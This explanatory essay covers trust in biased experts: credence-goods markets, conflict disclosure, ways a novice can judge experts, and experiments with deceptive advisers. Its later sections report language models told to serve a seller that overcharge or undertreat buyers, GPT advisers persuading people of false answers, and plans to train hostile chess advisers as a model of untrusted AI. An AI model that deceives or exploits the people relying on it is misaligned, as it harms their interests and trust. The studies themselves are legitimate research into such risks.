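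*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) looks for what other cases of this kind have in common. Customers can stay away, and anything the expert might do to make them want to come could also look like the work of a bad expert. Honest mechanics, for example, sometimes have to replace engines, which can make them look dishonest. The paper suggests that doctors and stockbrokers may face the same problem. In chess, an honest adviser whose best move is a sacrifice risks looking like an enemy, as happened to one of the advisers in *Deception Chess*.

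The collapse depends on several other features of the market, which makes it more plausible as an account of lost trade than as a prediction that trade will vanish:

- Some mechanics may do the right repair whatever it costs their reputation. With the payoffs above, a customer who thinks there is more than a one in three chance of this will hire, whatever he thinks of the others. But Ely and colleagues find that a small number of them helps only if crooked mechanics are far rarer still.
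- Customers who return have a reason to put up with a doubtful repair in order to learn about the mechanic. Ely and Välimäki show that everyone can avoid the loss if all the parties have long-run aims.
- Forgetting does not necessarily help. In *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, customers see only the most recent repairs. If they see many, the market still fails, and if they see few, they never learn enough to change their decisions.

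Some evidence suggests that customers reward the verdict they hope for. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* found that Californian motorists were 30% more likely to return to an emissions inspector who had passed their car than to one who had failed it. Demand also depended on how often a firm failed other people's cars. This customer behaviour gives even an honest inspector a reason to pass a car that should fail, but the study does not show how many inspectors do so.

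Honest advisers are in this position when everyone knows which answer a dishonest adviser would prefer. If a chess player believes that enemies like to recommend sacrifices, honest masters will be reluctant to recommend them, even if the player is wrong. But Morris points out that if the hostile adviser wants the exact opposite of what the advisee wants, as in Sobel's model, there is always an equilibrium in which honest advisers tell the truth without harming their reputation. Such an enemy has no favourite answer for them to avoid.

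### Changing motives, unknown stakes and undetected lies

These models mostly assume that an honest adviser stays honest, but real advisers can take a bribe or change employers. In the game with the trap, suppose the advisee had proof that his adviser was honest when recommending the first door, but there was a 5% chance that someone had bribed the adviser since. The chance that the adviser was still honest would be 95%, too low for the advisee to follow him to the second door.

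Behaviour can also improve when types can change. Wolitzky describes a model by Mailath and Samuelson in which a firm is either competent or inept, and only a competent firm can choose to make an effort. If types never changed, a competent firm with a long enough record of good work could stop trying, because a single failure would hardly change customers' opinion of it. If an inept firm may always have replaced it, customers never become that certain, and the firm has to keep earning their confidence. When effort is easy enough, there is an equilibrium in which a competent firm always works hard. The same pressure might keep an adviser honest if he wants to stay in business, but it would have little effect on one who is waiting to commit a single large betrayal.

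The second assumption is that the advisee knows how much is at stake in each round. A less-informed advisee may not know which of his questions matters most. In the two-round example with a 60% chance of honesty, suppose the advisee believes that both stakes are 1, while the adviser knows that the second is 5. The advisee reasons that a hostile adviser would lie in the first round, so he takes a correct first answer as proof of honesty. But a hostile adviser also tells the truth in the first round, because he wants the advisee to trust him in the second, when more is at stake. The advisee then enters the second round wrongly certain that the adviser is honest.

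The third assumption is that lies come to light. If the adviser can make honest mistakes, a wrong answer doesn't prove that he lied. Suppose that honest advisers are right 75% of the time and that hostile ones, who have the same information, always recommend the opposite of what they believe. An advisee who was 60% sure at the start that his adviser was honest should still think, after one wrong answer, that there is a one in three chance he is. Morris finds that the possibility of such mistakes matters for honest advisers too. If the adviser's information were perfect, there would be an equilibrium in which both kinds told the truth in the first round, as long as they cared enough about the second round, because the advisee could treat any error as proof of bias.

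The advisee may also never get feedback. If the advisee in the two-round example did not learn whether the first answer was right, a hostile adviser could lie in both rounds without being found out. With a 60% chance that the adviser is honest, the advisee would still do best to follow the advice, but his average gain would fall from 2 to 1.2. With a 45% chance, it would fall from 0.8 to zero, because hostile advisers could make the advice worthless by telling the truth one time in eleven, as in the game with a single prize.

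## Mechanics, doctors and brokers: services the client cannot assess

A motorist whose car runs again after an expensive repair may never learn whether it needed a new engine or only a small adjustment. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term *credence good* for a service like this, whose need or quality the client cannot judge even after receiving it. Surgery and taxi rides through a strange city are other examples. Unlike the chess master, the mechanic usually carries out his own recommendation and earns money from it.

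Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways in which such a seller can cheat.

| Fraud | What the mechanic does | What the customer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Overtreatment | A big repair for a small fault | The car works |
| Undertreatment | A small repair for a big fault | The car still doesn't work |
| Overcharging | A small repair for a small fault, with a bill for a big one | The car works |

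Only undertreatment leaves the customer with something to complain about. After overtreatment or overcharging, he is as satisfied as if the mechanic had been honest.

### What keeps a seller honest

Suppose a car is equally likely to have a small fault or a big one, and a working car is worth 10 to its owner. A small repair costs the garage 2 and fixes only small faults. A big repair costs the garage 6 and fixes either kind of fault.

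If the customer can't see which repair the garage did, and can't punish it when the car fails, the garage will always do the small repair and bill him for the big one. He expects this, so he will pay at most 5 for an even chance of a working car. Together, the two sides gain an average of 3 per car, compared with 6 if the garage always did the right repair. If a working car were worth less than 4 to him, they wouldn't trade at all, because no price would suit both of them.

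*Liability* means the garage has to fix the fault, so it does the big repair when the car needs it. Otherwise it does the small one, because an unnecessary big repair costs it 4 more and doesn't raise the bill. It can still charge everyone for a big repair, but customers expect this and compare garages by their highest price. Competition pushes that price down to 4, the average cost of the right repair. Since every customer then pays the same amount, the garage gains nothing by lying about the fault.

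*Verifiability* means that the customer can see and prove which repair the garage did, for example by asking for the old part. This prevents the garage from charging for a repair it didn't do, but it may still do the wrong repair if that one pays better. If a small repair costs the garage 2 and a big one costs it 6, then at prices of 3 and 8 it earns more on the big repair and will always do that one. At prices of 4 and 7, it earns more on the small repair and will always do that one instead. At 3 and 7, it earns 1 either way and has no reason to lie. A customer who knows what each repair costs the garage can therefore work out its motive from the price list, even if he knows nothing about his car. Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge that this is a lot for him to know. They also assume that a seller who gains nothing by cheating will be honest.

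Either liability or verifiability is enough in their model if two other conditions hold. One is that customers have the repair done by the seller who made the diagnosis. Suppose instead that they can leave after a diagnosis, which costs them 1, and that half of them have small faults. Every garage is liable and charges a flat 4 for any repair, so each customer pays 5 in all. A new garage then offers only small repairs, at a price of 2, and sends all other cars away. A customer who tries it first pays 3 if the fault is small and 6 if it is big, or 4.5 on average, so everyone tries it first. The flat-price garages are left with only big faults and have to raise their price to 6. Customers now pay 3 or 8, an average of 5.5. This is more than the original 5 because half of them pay for two diagnoses, even though no garage has lied to them.

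The other condition is that customers are alike. A garage with no close competitors may know that some motorists are much more likely than others to have a big fault. It can make the most profit by selling an honest diagnosis at a high price to the low-risk motorists and a big repair at a reduced price, without a proper diagnosis, to the rest, even though some of their cars need only a small repair. Competition between garages removes this incentive.

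Real services often fail to meet these conditions. A badly repaired car may run for months, so a useful warranty has to last a long time, but the car may also break down in that time through bad luck or the owner's neglect. A mechanic can leave the old part in the boot as proof of the repair, but this means little to a customer who can't tell an oil filter from an air filter or be sure that the part came from his car. Medical treatment is even harder to assess, because some illnesses have no effective treatment, others respond only sometimes, and a court can't easily establish whether a patient is still in pain. A patient under anaesthetic can't watch the operation, and most people couldn't say whether a dentist had done a root canal under their new crown.

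Taxi rides come closer to the ideal. The meter records the distance and the passenger pays on arrival, so the driver can cheat only by taking a detour. A fixed starting charge gives the driver a reason to finish quickly and find another passenger. This incentive is weak on a quiet night, when there may be nobody else to pick up.

### How experts treat real clients

One way to detect the problem is to compare what experts do for clients with what they do for themselves. Levitt and Syverson (2008) made this comparison for American estate agents in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*. An agent on, say, a 2% commission gains only £200 if her client holds out for another £10,000, and meanwhile she has to keep showing the house. She therefore has a reason to tell him that a low offer is a good one. When agents sold their own homes, they waited 9.5 days longer than other sellers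 of comparable houses and got 3.7% more, which is about £11,000 on a £300,000 house. Agents' homes may be better in ways that the sales records don't show, which would exaggerate the effect on price but would not obviously explain the longer wait.

Anyone who thinks about the estate agent's commission can see her bias. Her client still can't correct for it easily, because he doesn't know what the next buyer would offer.

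Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations. Doctors may be healthier or more wary of surgery than other people, so some of the extra operations may have been warranted. Other research they review found that caesarean rates varied with how much more insurers paid for caesareans than for ordinary births.

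Field experiments can give stronger evidence, because the researchers know in advance what the client needs. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment on taxi rides in Athens. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city, and were more likely to manipulate the bill when passengers seemed not to know the local tariffs. *Insurance Coverage of Customers Induces Dishonesty of Sellers in Markets for Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2016) describes a test in which computers with a known fault were taken to repair shops. The average bill was about €70, but it was more than 80% higher when the customer mentioned that an insurer would pay. Most of the increase came from unnecessary parts and inflated working time.

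For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. More than a quarter recommended treatment. Most gave the right advice, even though the patient probably couldn't have detected a wrong diagnosis. Some of the dentists who recommended treatment may have made an honest mistake, but those with spare appointments recommended it more often, which suggests that money influenced the diagnosis.

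### Liability and visibility in the laboratory

Field researchers can rarely change the rules of a market. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested different rules in an experiment where 936 students played buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. Costs and values were the same as in the garage example above, and anyone who did not trade received 1.6 for the round. The experiment varied whether sellers were liable, whether buyers could see what they had received, whether buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and whether they could choose between sellers.

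The theory predicts no trade when none of these protections is in place. Prices had to be whole numbers, so a buyer who expected the worst would pay no more than 3, leaving the seller a profit of 1, which is less than she could get by not trading. In fact, buyers traded about half the time. Sellers undertreated 53% of the buyers who needed the big repair, and the market achieved less than 20% of the possible gains from trade. With liability, buyers traded over 80% of the time, and the market achieved over 80% of the possible gains.

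Visibility made no significant difference, although it was expected to work equally well. In theory, sellers would earn buyers' trust by setting prices that gave them the same profit on both repairs, which would remove the temptation to choose the wrong one. Few sellers did this. Most set prices that made the small repair more profitable, and the rate of undertreatment was 60%.

Letting buyers recognise sellers had little effect on how well the market worked. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often did the small repair when the buyer needed the big one. These buyers learned after every round whether the repair had worked, so they had more feedback than many patients or investors get.

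Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from October 2024, as the seller in a single-round version of the same kind of market. When copies of the model were both buyers and sellers, every buyer traded if sellers were liable, and none did if they were not. Newer models may behave differently.

The model's honesty depended heavily on its instructions. When told to maximise its own payoff, with no liability or visibility, it always did the small repair and charged for the big one. It also cheated substantially when it was given no aim. When told to maximise the two sides' total payoff, it generally did the right repair, but once sellers were liable it overcharged 92% of the time, since overcharging moves money from buyer to seller without changing the total. When told to care about fairness, it charged the honest price 98% of the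 time.

Erlei then let people buy from the model, which had instructions to maximise a human seller's income. Without liability or visibility, between 44% and 50% of buyers chose to trade, compared with 66% when the sellers were people. Their suspicion was justified, since four buyers facing the basic version of the model earned 3.6 in total, less than the 6.4 they would have earned by not trading. Four buyers facing human sellers earned 7.4. Liability removed the difference in trust, and about 78% of buyers traded with either kind of seller. It did not stop the model from charging high prices, so most of the extra gains still went to the sellers.

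### Telling the client about the conflict

Regulators often require advisers to disclose their conflicts of interest, which in principle reveals a hidden motive to the client. Disclosure helps only if the client knows how much to discount the advice and the adviser doesn't respond by exaggerating more.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment on disclosing conflicts of interest. Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins seen only briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who could examine it closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Advisers with a conflict recommended even higher figures when they knew the guessers had been told about it. The guessers lowered their estimates somewhat, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off.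 They probably adjusted too little partly because a number is hard to ignore once heard, even from a suspect source. They also had no way of knowing how far the conflict had moved the figure. Advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once the guessers had fair warning.

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after he disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow his advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure weakened when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private.

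Erlei's market gives a more favourable result. Human sellers could hand their decisions to the language model and choose its instructions, and most did so. With no liability or visibility, 53% of sellers chose a model instructed to serve only the seller when buyers could not see the instructions. When buyers could see them, that share fell to 11%, while the share choosing a model instructed to maximise the total payoff rose from 20% to 58%. The proportion of buyers who traded rose from 66% to 80%. When every model was instructed to serve the seller, disclosure reduced trade from 70% to 56%, but buyers earned more because fewer of them were defrauded.

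After the warning, a guesser with one biased adviser had to estimate the size of the bias, while a buyer in Erlei's market could go to another seller. The model couldn't change its instructions in response to the disclosure, and the human sellers did not know when they chose those instructions that buyers might see them. Sellers who expected disclosure might have chosen kind-sounding instructions and looked for another way to profit. Buyers could rely on the instructions they saw because the experimenter guaranteed that the model had them, but in an ordinary market someone would have to verify that.

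### Why most clients get tolerable service

Despite these temptations, most people find a mechanic or dentist they are reasonably content with. Some of that contentment is weak evidence of honest service, since customers who are overtreated or overcharged can be satisfied too. But much of the service is honest, for reasons that vary in how much they depend on someone being able to check the work.

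Legal liability had the largest effect in the laboratory, where the computer enforced it perfectly. Outside the laboratory, a court has to decide whether the repair caused the car to fail, and it will usually need another mechanic's opinion. Liability therefore protects clients well when failure is obvious and has few possible causes. It gives much less protection to a pension adviser's client, who may discover a poor result 20 years later and be unable to show that the advice caused it.

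A licence is evidence that an expert was once competent. It discourages dishonesty only if the licensing body can recognise misconduct and take the licence away, which requires other experts to examine some of the work. A dentist who knows that a colleague may look at some of his X-rays has a reason to be careful with every patient, as long as he can't predict which X-rays the colleague will see.

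Repeat customers can punish a garage only for problems they notice. A garage that wants to keep them therefore has good reason to make sure their cars run, but much less reason to avoid unnecessary repairs. Repeat business can even discourage honest work, because a mechanic may avoid making a needed engine replacement for fear of looking like a crook.

Conscience is the only safeguard that works without anyone checking. In the 2011 experiment, with no liability or visibility, 27% of sellers did the right repair in all 16 rounds, although cheating would have paid better, while more than a quarter cheated at every opportunity. In Erlei's market with human sellers, about 70% intended to be honest with all four of their possible customers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that professional ethics may work reasonably well in place of liability for individual doctors, but not for profit-seeking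 institutions. A client can benefit from widespread honesty without knowing whether his own adviser is honest. The risk is greater if dishonest people have a particular reason to seek the job, as they would if a great deal of money depended on the client's decision.

Clients can also arrange for the adviser to earn the same whatever he recommends. Many countries do this by separating doctors from pharmacies, so that the person who prescribes a drug doesn't profit from selling it. In Japan, where doctors often do both, Dulleck and colleagues cite evidence that prescriptions respond to the profit on each drug, even after allowing for the patient's health. Separating the two jobs protects patients who know nothing about medicine, without anyone having to judge each prescription. But it removes only the motive the rule's designers knew about, and a doctor who doesn't sell drugs can still take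 secret payments from a drug company.

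## How a non-expert can judge experts

Even if a doctor earns nothing from a prescription, the patient still has to judge whether the doctor is competent. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks how anyone could tell a true physician from a pretender. He argues that testing a physician means questioning him about health and disease, and that only someone who knows medicine can tell good answers from bad. He concludes that craftsmen can recognise only others of their own craft. If he is right, a patient who doesn't know medicine can't tell which doctors are competent.

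In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates describes a dream of a city where anyone who falsely claims to be a pilot, doctor or general is found out. Even there, a real doctor could poison his patient. The dialogue's puzzle is about advisers who lack knowledge, but an adviser with a hidden motive may have plenty of it.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice who has no opinions he trusts on a subject can choose between two experts who disagree. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layman's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replied that a novice can have evidence about the speaker even if he has none about the subject. Suppose a man sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed hears someone describe the passing traffic. If he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, he has good reason to stop believing the description, even though he has not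 checked it against the traffic.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track record. Only signs of interest bear directly on what the expert wants. The others mainly help to show whether he knows his subject, so a chess master who has secretly bet against the player he advises could still look trustworthy by those measures.

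### Arguments and manner

Goldman calls a statement *exoteric* if a novice can check it from his own knowledge and *esoteric* if he can't. Much of an expert's argument is esoteric, and the novice also can't judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion. But he can watch the experts respond to objections. If one has an answer to every objection and his rival leaves several unanswered, Goldman thinks the novice has some reason to believe that the first expert knows more.

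An adviser who knows that a novice is judging experts by how often they answer objections will make sure he always has an answer, even a bad one, since the novice can't tell the difference. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth replies as a possible sign of knowledge, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. When a novice has only one adviser, there is no rival expert to raise objections.

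People also try to judge honesty from a speaker's manner, and they do it badly. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 research reports in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, with no special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and believed 61% of the true statements.

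Given those figures, a non-expert should change his mind only a little based on whether an adviser seems truthful. Suppose he is 80% sure that his adviser is telling the truth. He should be about 82% sure if the adviser seems truthful, and about 77% sure if he seems to be lying.

An honest expert's manner can also count against them. Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed. *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, a later review, found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. A specialist who hesitates because the question is hard may therefore look more like a liar than a hostile expert who speaks fluently. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo later found that people believed liars who seemed credible more often than truth-tellers who did not.

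The typical statement in these studies lasted less than a minute, and Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judge already knew the speaker. A patient may be better at telling whether a doctor he has seen for years is being honest, but the doctor has also had years to learn what reassures him.

### Agreement, credentials and interests

A second opinion is worth much less if the second expert got it from the first. Suppose the advisee thinks a diagnosis is as likely to be right as wrong, and each doctor would judge it correctly 80% of the time. One doctor's support makes the odds 4 to 1 in its favour. Each further doctor who independently examines the patient and agrees multiplies the odds by four, so ten would make them more than a million to one. If the other nine only repeat what the first told them, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and three independent doctors who disagreed would outweigh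 all ten.

Goldman proves the general point with probabilities. Let H be the claim, X the first expert and Y the second. Once the advisee knows that X believes H, learning that Y agrees multiplies the odds on H by

P(Y agrees, if X believes H and H is true) / P(Y agrees, if X believes H and H is false).

A disciple who accepts whatever his guru believes is certain to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y follows X 40% of the time whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement is evidence only if he might have caught X's mistake, for example by running his own experiment or looking for faults in X's reasoning. Goldman expects scientists to criticise one another in this way often enough that their agreement is usually some evidence.

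Experts who share a motive can be just as dependent on one another as experts who follow the same guru. Suppose an advisee consults experts who always know the truth, but there is a 10% chance that a company has paid all of them to recommend its product whatever its quality. If they all recommend it, the odds that it is good rise tenfold, whether he has asked two experts or a thousand, because the company would have paid the thousand as well.

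Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since examiners award them to people who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that the examiners consider basic. A medical degree is useful evidence of skill because it is much harder to fake than confidence. But a hostile doctor may have earned his degree honestly, years before anyone offered him a bribe. If the patient relies on him to recommend other doctors, he can also use his standing to vouch for accomplices.

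Evidence that an expert has a stake in the advice is often among the easiest for a novice to find. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have paid for research on drugs that already looked promising, which could explain part of the gap, but a reader should still take the gap into account. If one of two experts has a reason to mislead a novice and the other apparently doesn't, the novice should trust the second more, all else being equal.

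An adviser who expects the advisee to look for conflicts of interest has a reason to hide his. A declared conflict is therefore stronger evidence of bias than a declaration of no conflicts is of honesty. Goldman adds that a whole field may share a bias, for instance because all its members exaggerate their findings to attract funding. A novice can't then discover the bias by consulting more experts in that field.

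### Learning from an adviser's record

Goldman thinks track record may be the novice's best evidence, because a statement he can't check today may be easy to check later. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Most people alive now can't tell whether it is true, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see for themselves. The owner of a broken air conditioner can't say which repair it needs, but he can feel whether the air is cold afterwards. An expert who repeatedly picks the right remedy from thousands of possibilities is unlikely to be guessing. This answers Socrates, at least about skill, because the novice doesn't have to learn medicine to see that patients recover.

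A good record can also limit the harm that hostile advisers do. Suppose an advisee has eight advisers, one of whom is never wrong, but he doesn't know which. Every question has two possible answers, and he learns the right one after acting. He follows the majority, picks either side in a tie, and permanently drops every adviser who was wrong.

With this rule, he makes at most three mistakes, however many questions he asks. Whenever he is wrong, at least half of his remaining advisers are wrong too, and he drops them. After one mistake he has at most four advisers left, after two mistakes at most two, and after three only the adviser who is never wrong. With a thousand advisers, he would make at most nine mistakes.

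The other seven may be fools or enemies, and may even conspire. They can mislead him at the start only if at least four of them lie, and he then drops all who lied. He doesn't need to find out which adviser is reliable. Several of the others may stay with him for years, but only as long as they keep giving the right answers.

If none of the advisers is perfect, dropping people after one error could leave him with nobody. Littlestone and Warmuth (1994), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, studied a more forgiving rule. Each adviser starts with one vote, and the advisee halves the vote of anyone who is wrong. Each of his own mistakes then removes at least a quarter of all the remaining votes, because at least half of them were on the wrong side. If the best of the eight advisers has been wrong twice, he still has a quarter of a vote, so the total cannot have fallen below that. The number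 of mistakes, M, must therefore satisfy

8 × (3/4)^M ≥ 1/4,

which allows at most 12.

Both rules work only if the advisee learns which answers were right. Otherwise he has no reason to drop anyone, and seven hostile advisers could outvote the reliable one every time. The rules also limit how many mistakes he makes, but not how serious they are. Conspirators who know which questions matter most can lie about those and tell the truth about the rest, just as a lone hostile adviser does to build false trust. Three mistakes that cost £100 each are acceptable in return for years of good advice, but a limit of three doesn't protect a patient if the first mistake kills him.

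### Forecasts from someone who knows nothing

An adviser's record is harder to judge if he gives probabilities. A forecaster who put the chance of rain at 70% wasn't necessarily wrong if the day stayed dry. One natural test is *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which he said 70%, about 20% of the days for which he said 20%, and so on.

A forecaster can pass a calibration test without being useful. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, but he has missed an obvious pattern. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass in the long run, whatever the weather does, if he chooses his forecasts partly at random and keeps track of his own results.

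A simple method of this kind uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on to 100%. It can't have rained too seldom after forecasts of 0%, or too often after forecasts of 100%. So unless one of the forecasts has no error to correct, some two neighbouring forecasts, say 40% and 50%, must have had too much rain after the lower and too little after the higher. The forecaster chooses between those two at random. If it rains, a forecast of 50% will improve his record and a forecast of 40% will make it worse. If it stays dry, the reverse is true. With the right odds, the two effects almost cancel out on average. Even an enemy who knew the method and controlled the weather couldn't make him fail, as long as the enemy had to set the weather before seeing which forecast was chosen.

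Stricter tests of a single forecaster have similar problems, but comparing two forecasters can work. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, showed that if one of the two knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify him within a fixed time, unless the other's forecasts are so similar that it hardly matters which one is chosen. The test picks the forecaster who gave the higher probability to what happened.

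Suppose the chance of rain is 90% on half of all days and 10% on the rest. An informed forecaster gives the correct chance each day, and an ignorant one always says 50%. Both are calibrated. Over ten days, the outcome the informed forecaster called more likely will typically happen nine times, so the probability he gave to the whole sequence is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 3.9%. The ignorant one gave it 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. After only ten days, the record favours the informed forecaster by about 40 to 1.

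This test assumes that the informed forecaster reports what he knows. It can expose ignorance, but a hostile expert who knows as much as an honest one can make the same forecasts until he decides to lie.

### How people use an AI adviser's record

Few people track an adviser's record as carefully as these rules require. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on how people respond when a chatbot builds up a good or bad record. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

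In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, using false information if necessary. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers told participants that the adviser might not always be correct, but not that it had been assigned a side.

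The 123 participants in the first experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. In both experiments, the last question was one that the participant had been unsure about, and the adviser was right about it half the time. In the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 420 participants to receive feedback or not. Their last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how often it succeeded.

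| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Confident and right, with feedback | Confident and right, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, people in the third experiment followed the previously helpful adviser 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the helpful adviser 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce how often people followed an adviser unless someone told them the answers were wrong.

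The 67% is less reassuring than it looks, because these participants had been right before an adviser that had been right four times talked them into a wrong answer. Feedback protected people from an adviser that had always misled them, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to one that misled them only on the last question.

People without feedback could sometimes recognize bad arguments. In the third experiment's conversations, when the adviser disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the right answer and 48% of the time if it wasn't. But those who had heard only false arguments were no more suspicious of the adviser on the last question. Even with feedback, participants in the first experiment had trouble telling a hostile adviser from an incompetent one. On a seven-point scale, they rated the adviser that was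 always wrong 5.7 for making mistakes and 5.9 for having instructions to mislead.

Some of the 420 participants saw a one-line hint from the AI instead of having a conversation with it. Among those who got feedback, 25% followed the hint on the last question if earlier hints had been right, and 6% did if they had been wrong. The conversation was more persuasive than the hint in every condition, so being able to question the adviser didn't protect people. Participants who claimed more expertise in the subject were no harder to persuade.

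The fourth experiment compared human advisers with an AI, the newer GPT-5. Some of the 386 participants played the adviser, and everyone who received advice also got feedback. Each adviser was right on either all or half of the first four questions. Across all questions, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. On the last question, the AI persuaded 90% of people when it had a perfect record and 55% when it had a mixed one. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, and the difference between those two figures was not significant.

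The human advisers were ordinary participants arguing for whichever answer the researchers gave them, and they often explained even a correct answer badly, so the comparison doesn't show that people would trust a chatbot more than a doctor. On the first question, before it had any record, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for the human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems tends to start high and fall when people see errors.

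Participants had little reason to be careful, because they earned nothing extra for a correct answer. Those in the first three experiments were students at one American university, and the 67% and 21% figures came from groups of only about 50 people each. Participants knew the adviser only from five short conversations in one sitting. The fourth experiment had no group without feedback. People might learn more over months of use, or when their own money or health was at stake.

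## Experiments with lying advisers in chess and other games

The advisers in those chatbot experiments defended one answer at a time, so a successful lie affected only one question. A game of chess has dozens of decisions that depend on one another, so an adviser can earn the player's trust with good advice on early moves and then mislead the player on a later one.

Chess also lets experimenters measure things that are hard to measure in medicine or finance. Players have ratings, so an experimenter can choose the size of the knowledge gap. A player rated 400 points above his opponent can expect to score about ten out of every eleven points, counting a draw as half a point. After the game, a chess program can show which advice was good. With best play on both sides, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Nobody can calculate the correct result for most positions, but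 the programs are strong enough to settle almost any disagreement between amateurs.

Strong moves often look odd to weaker players, which makes an honest adviser's job harder. Computers have worked out perfect play for endgames with up to six pieces, and Miller and colleagues cite a study of these endgames in which the best moves sometimes look weird to a human. In 2017 the company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. It beat Stockfish, then the strongest program, by 28 wins to none with 72 draws, in a style that many players found alien.

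### How to train a hostile adviser

In 2020, Miller and colleagues proposed training chess advisers with AlphaZero's method. Four programs would learn together or in parallel: an advisee, its opponent, a friendly adviser and a hostile one. The advisers would be stronger because they had more computing power. Before each move, the adviser would send the advisee a message, which might be a single move, several moves, or moves with reasons. People would replace the advisee only later, because the training needs millions of games.

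The opponent would train separately, so that it never learned to allow for the advisers. It would be exactly as strong as the advisee playing without advice, so any difference in results would show the effect of the advice. To test whether the advisee was listening, the experimenters could have it choose a move first, then let it keep that move or switch to one the adviser proposed. They would mainly look for the chance of honesty below which the advisee ignored the advice altogether. A threshold of 40% would be worse than one of 20%, because advice would then be useless unless the adviser was quite likely to be honest.

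A hostile adviser has to know what its advisee will overlook, which depends on the advisee as well as the position. Miller and colleagues mention a customised version of AlphaZero that had some success predicting when human players would make a significant mistake.

The timing of the bad advice matters too. If the player notices the flaw in a plan before it has done any damage, perhaps because the opponent failed to exploit it, he will stop listening. But an adviser who spends too long building trust with good moves may put the player in such a strong position that he can win without further help. The two-door game does not limit false trust in this way, because its trap is just as deadly however well the advisee has done so far.

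Miller and colleagues also suggested giving the player several advisers, most of them hostile, and letting them argue in front of him. Three years later, a group of volunteers tried this with people.

### Two games of Deception Chess

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, had suggested such an experiment as a model of people asking AI systems they cannot trust how to make AI safe. In October 2023 a member of the forum LessWrong who writes as Zane asked for volunteers. The player would have three advisers, one honest and two lying, and would face an opponent stronger than the player but weaker than the advisers. The player should therefore lose when playing alone, but win if he could tell good advice from bad.

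| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, rated about 800 to 900 | Max, new to chess |
| Advisers' ratings | About 1500 to 1600 | About 1900 |
| Opponent | The program Komodo 12, about 1200 to 1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 |
| Time used, out of 3 hours | About 2.5 hours | A little over 2 hours |
| Result | Win | Loss |

The ratings for the first game are Zane's rough estimates on the US Chess Federation scale. Those for the second come from Chess.com, where ratings are higher, especially for its computer players.

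*Deception Chess* reports that in the first game, Zane was the honest adviser and Adam Yedidia and a player called Aphyer were the liars. Nobody had told either liar who the other was. They discussed each move with Alex in an online chat, and both began by recommending good moves.

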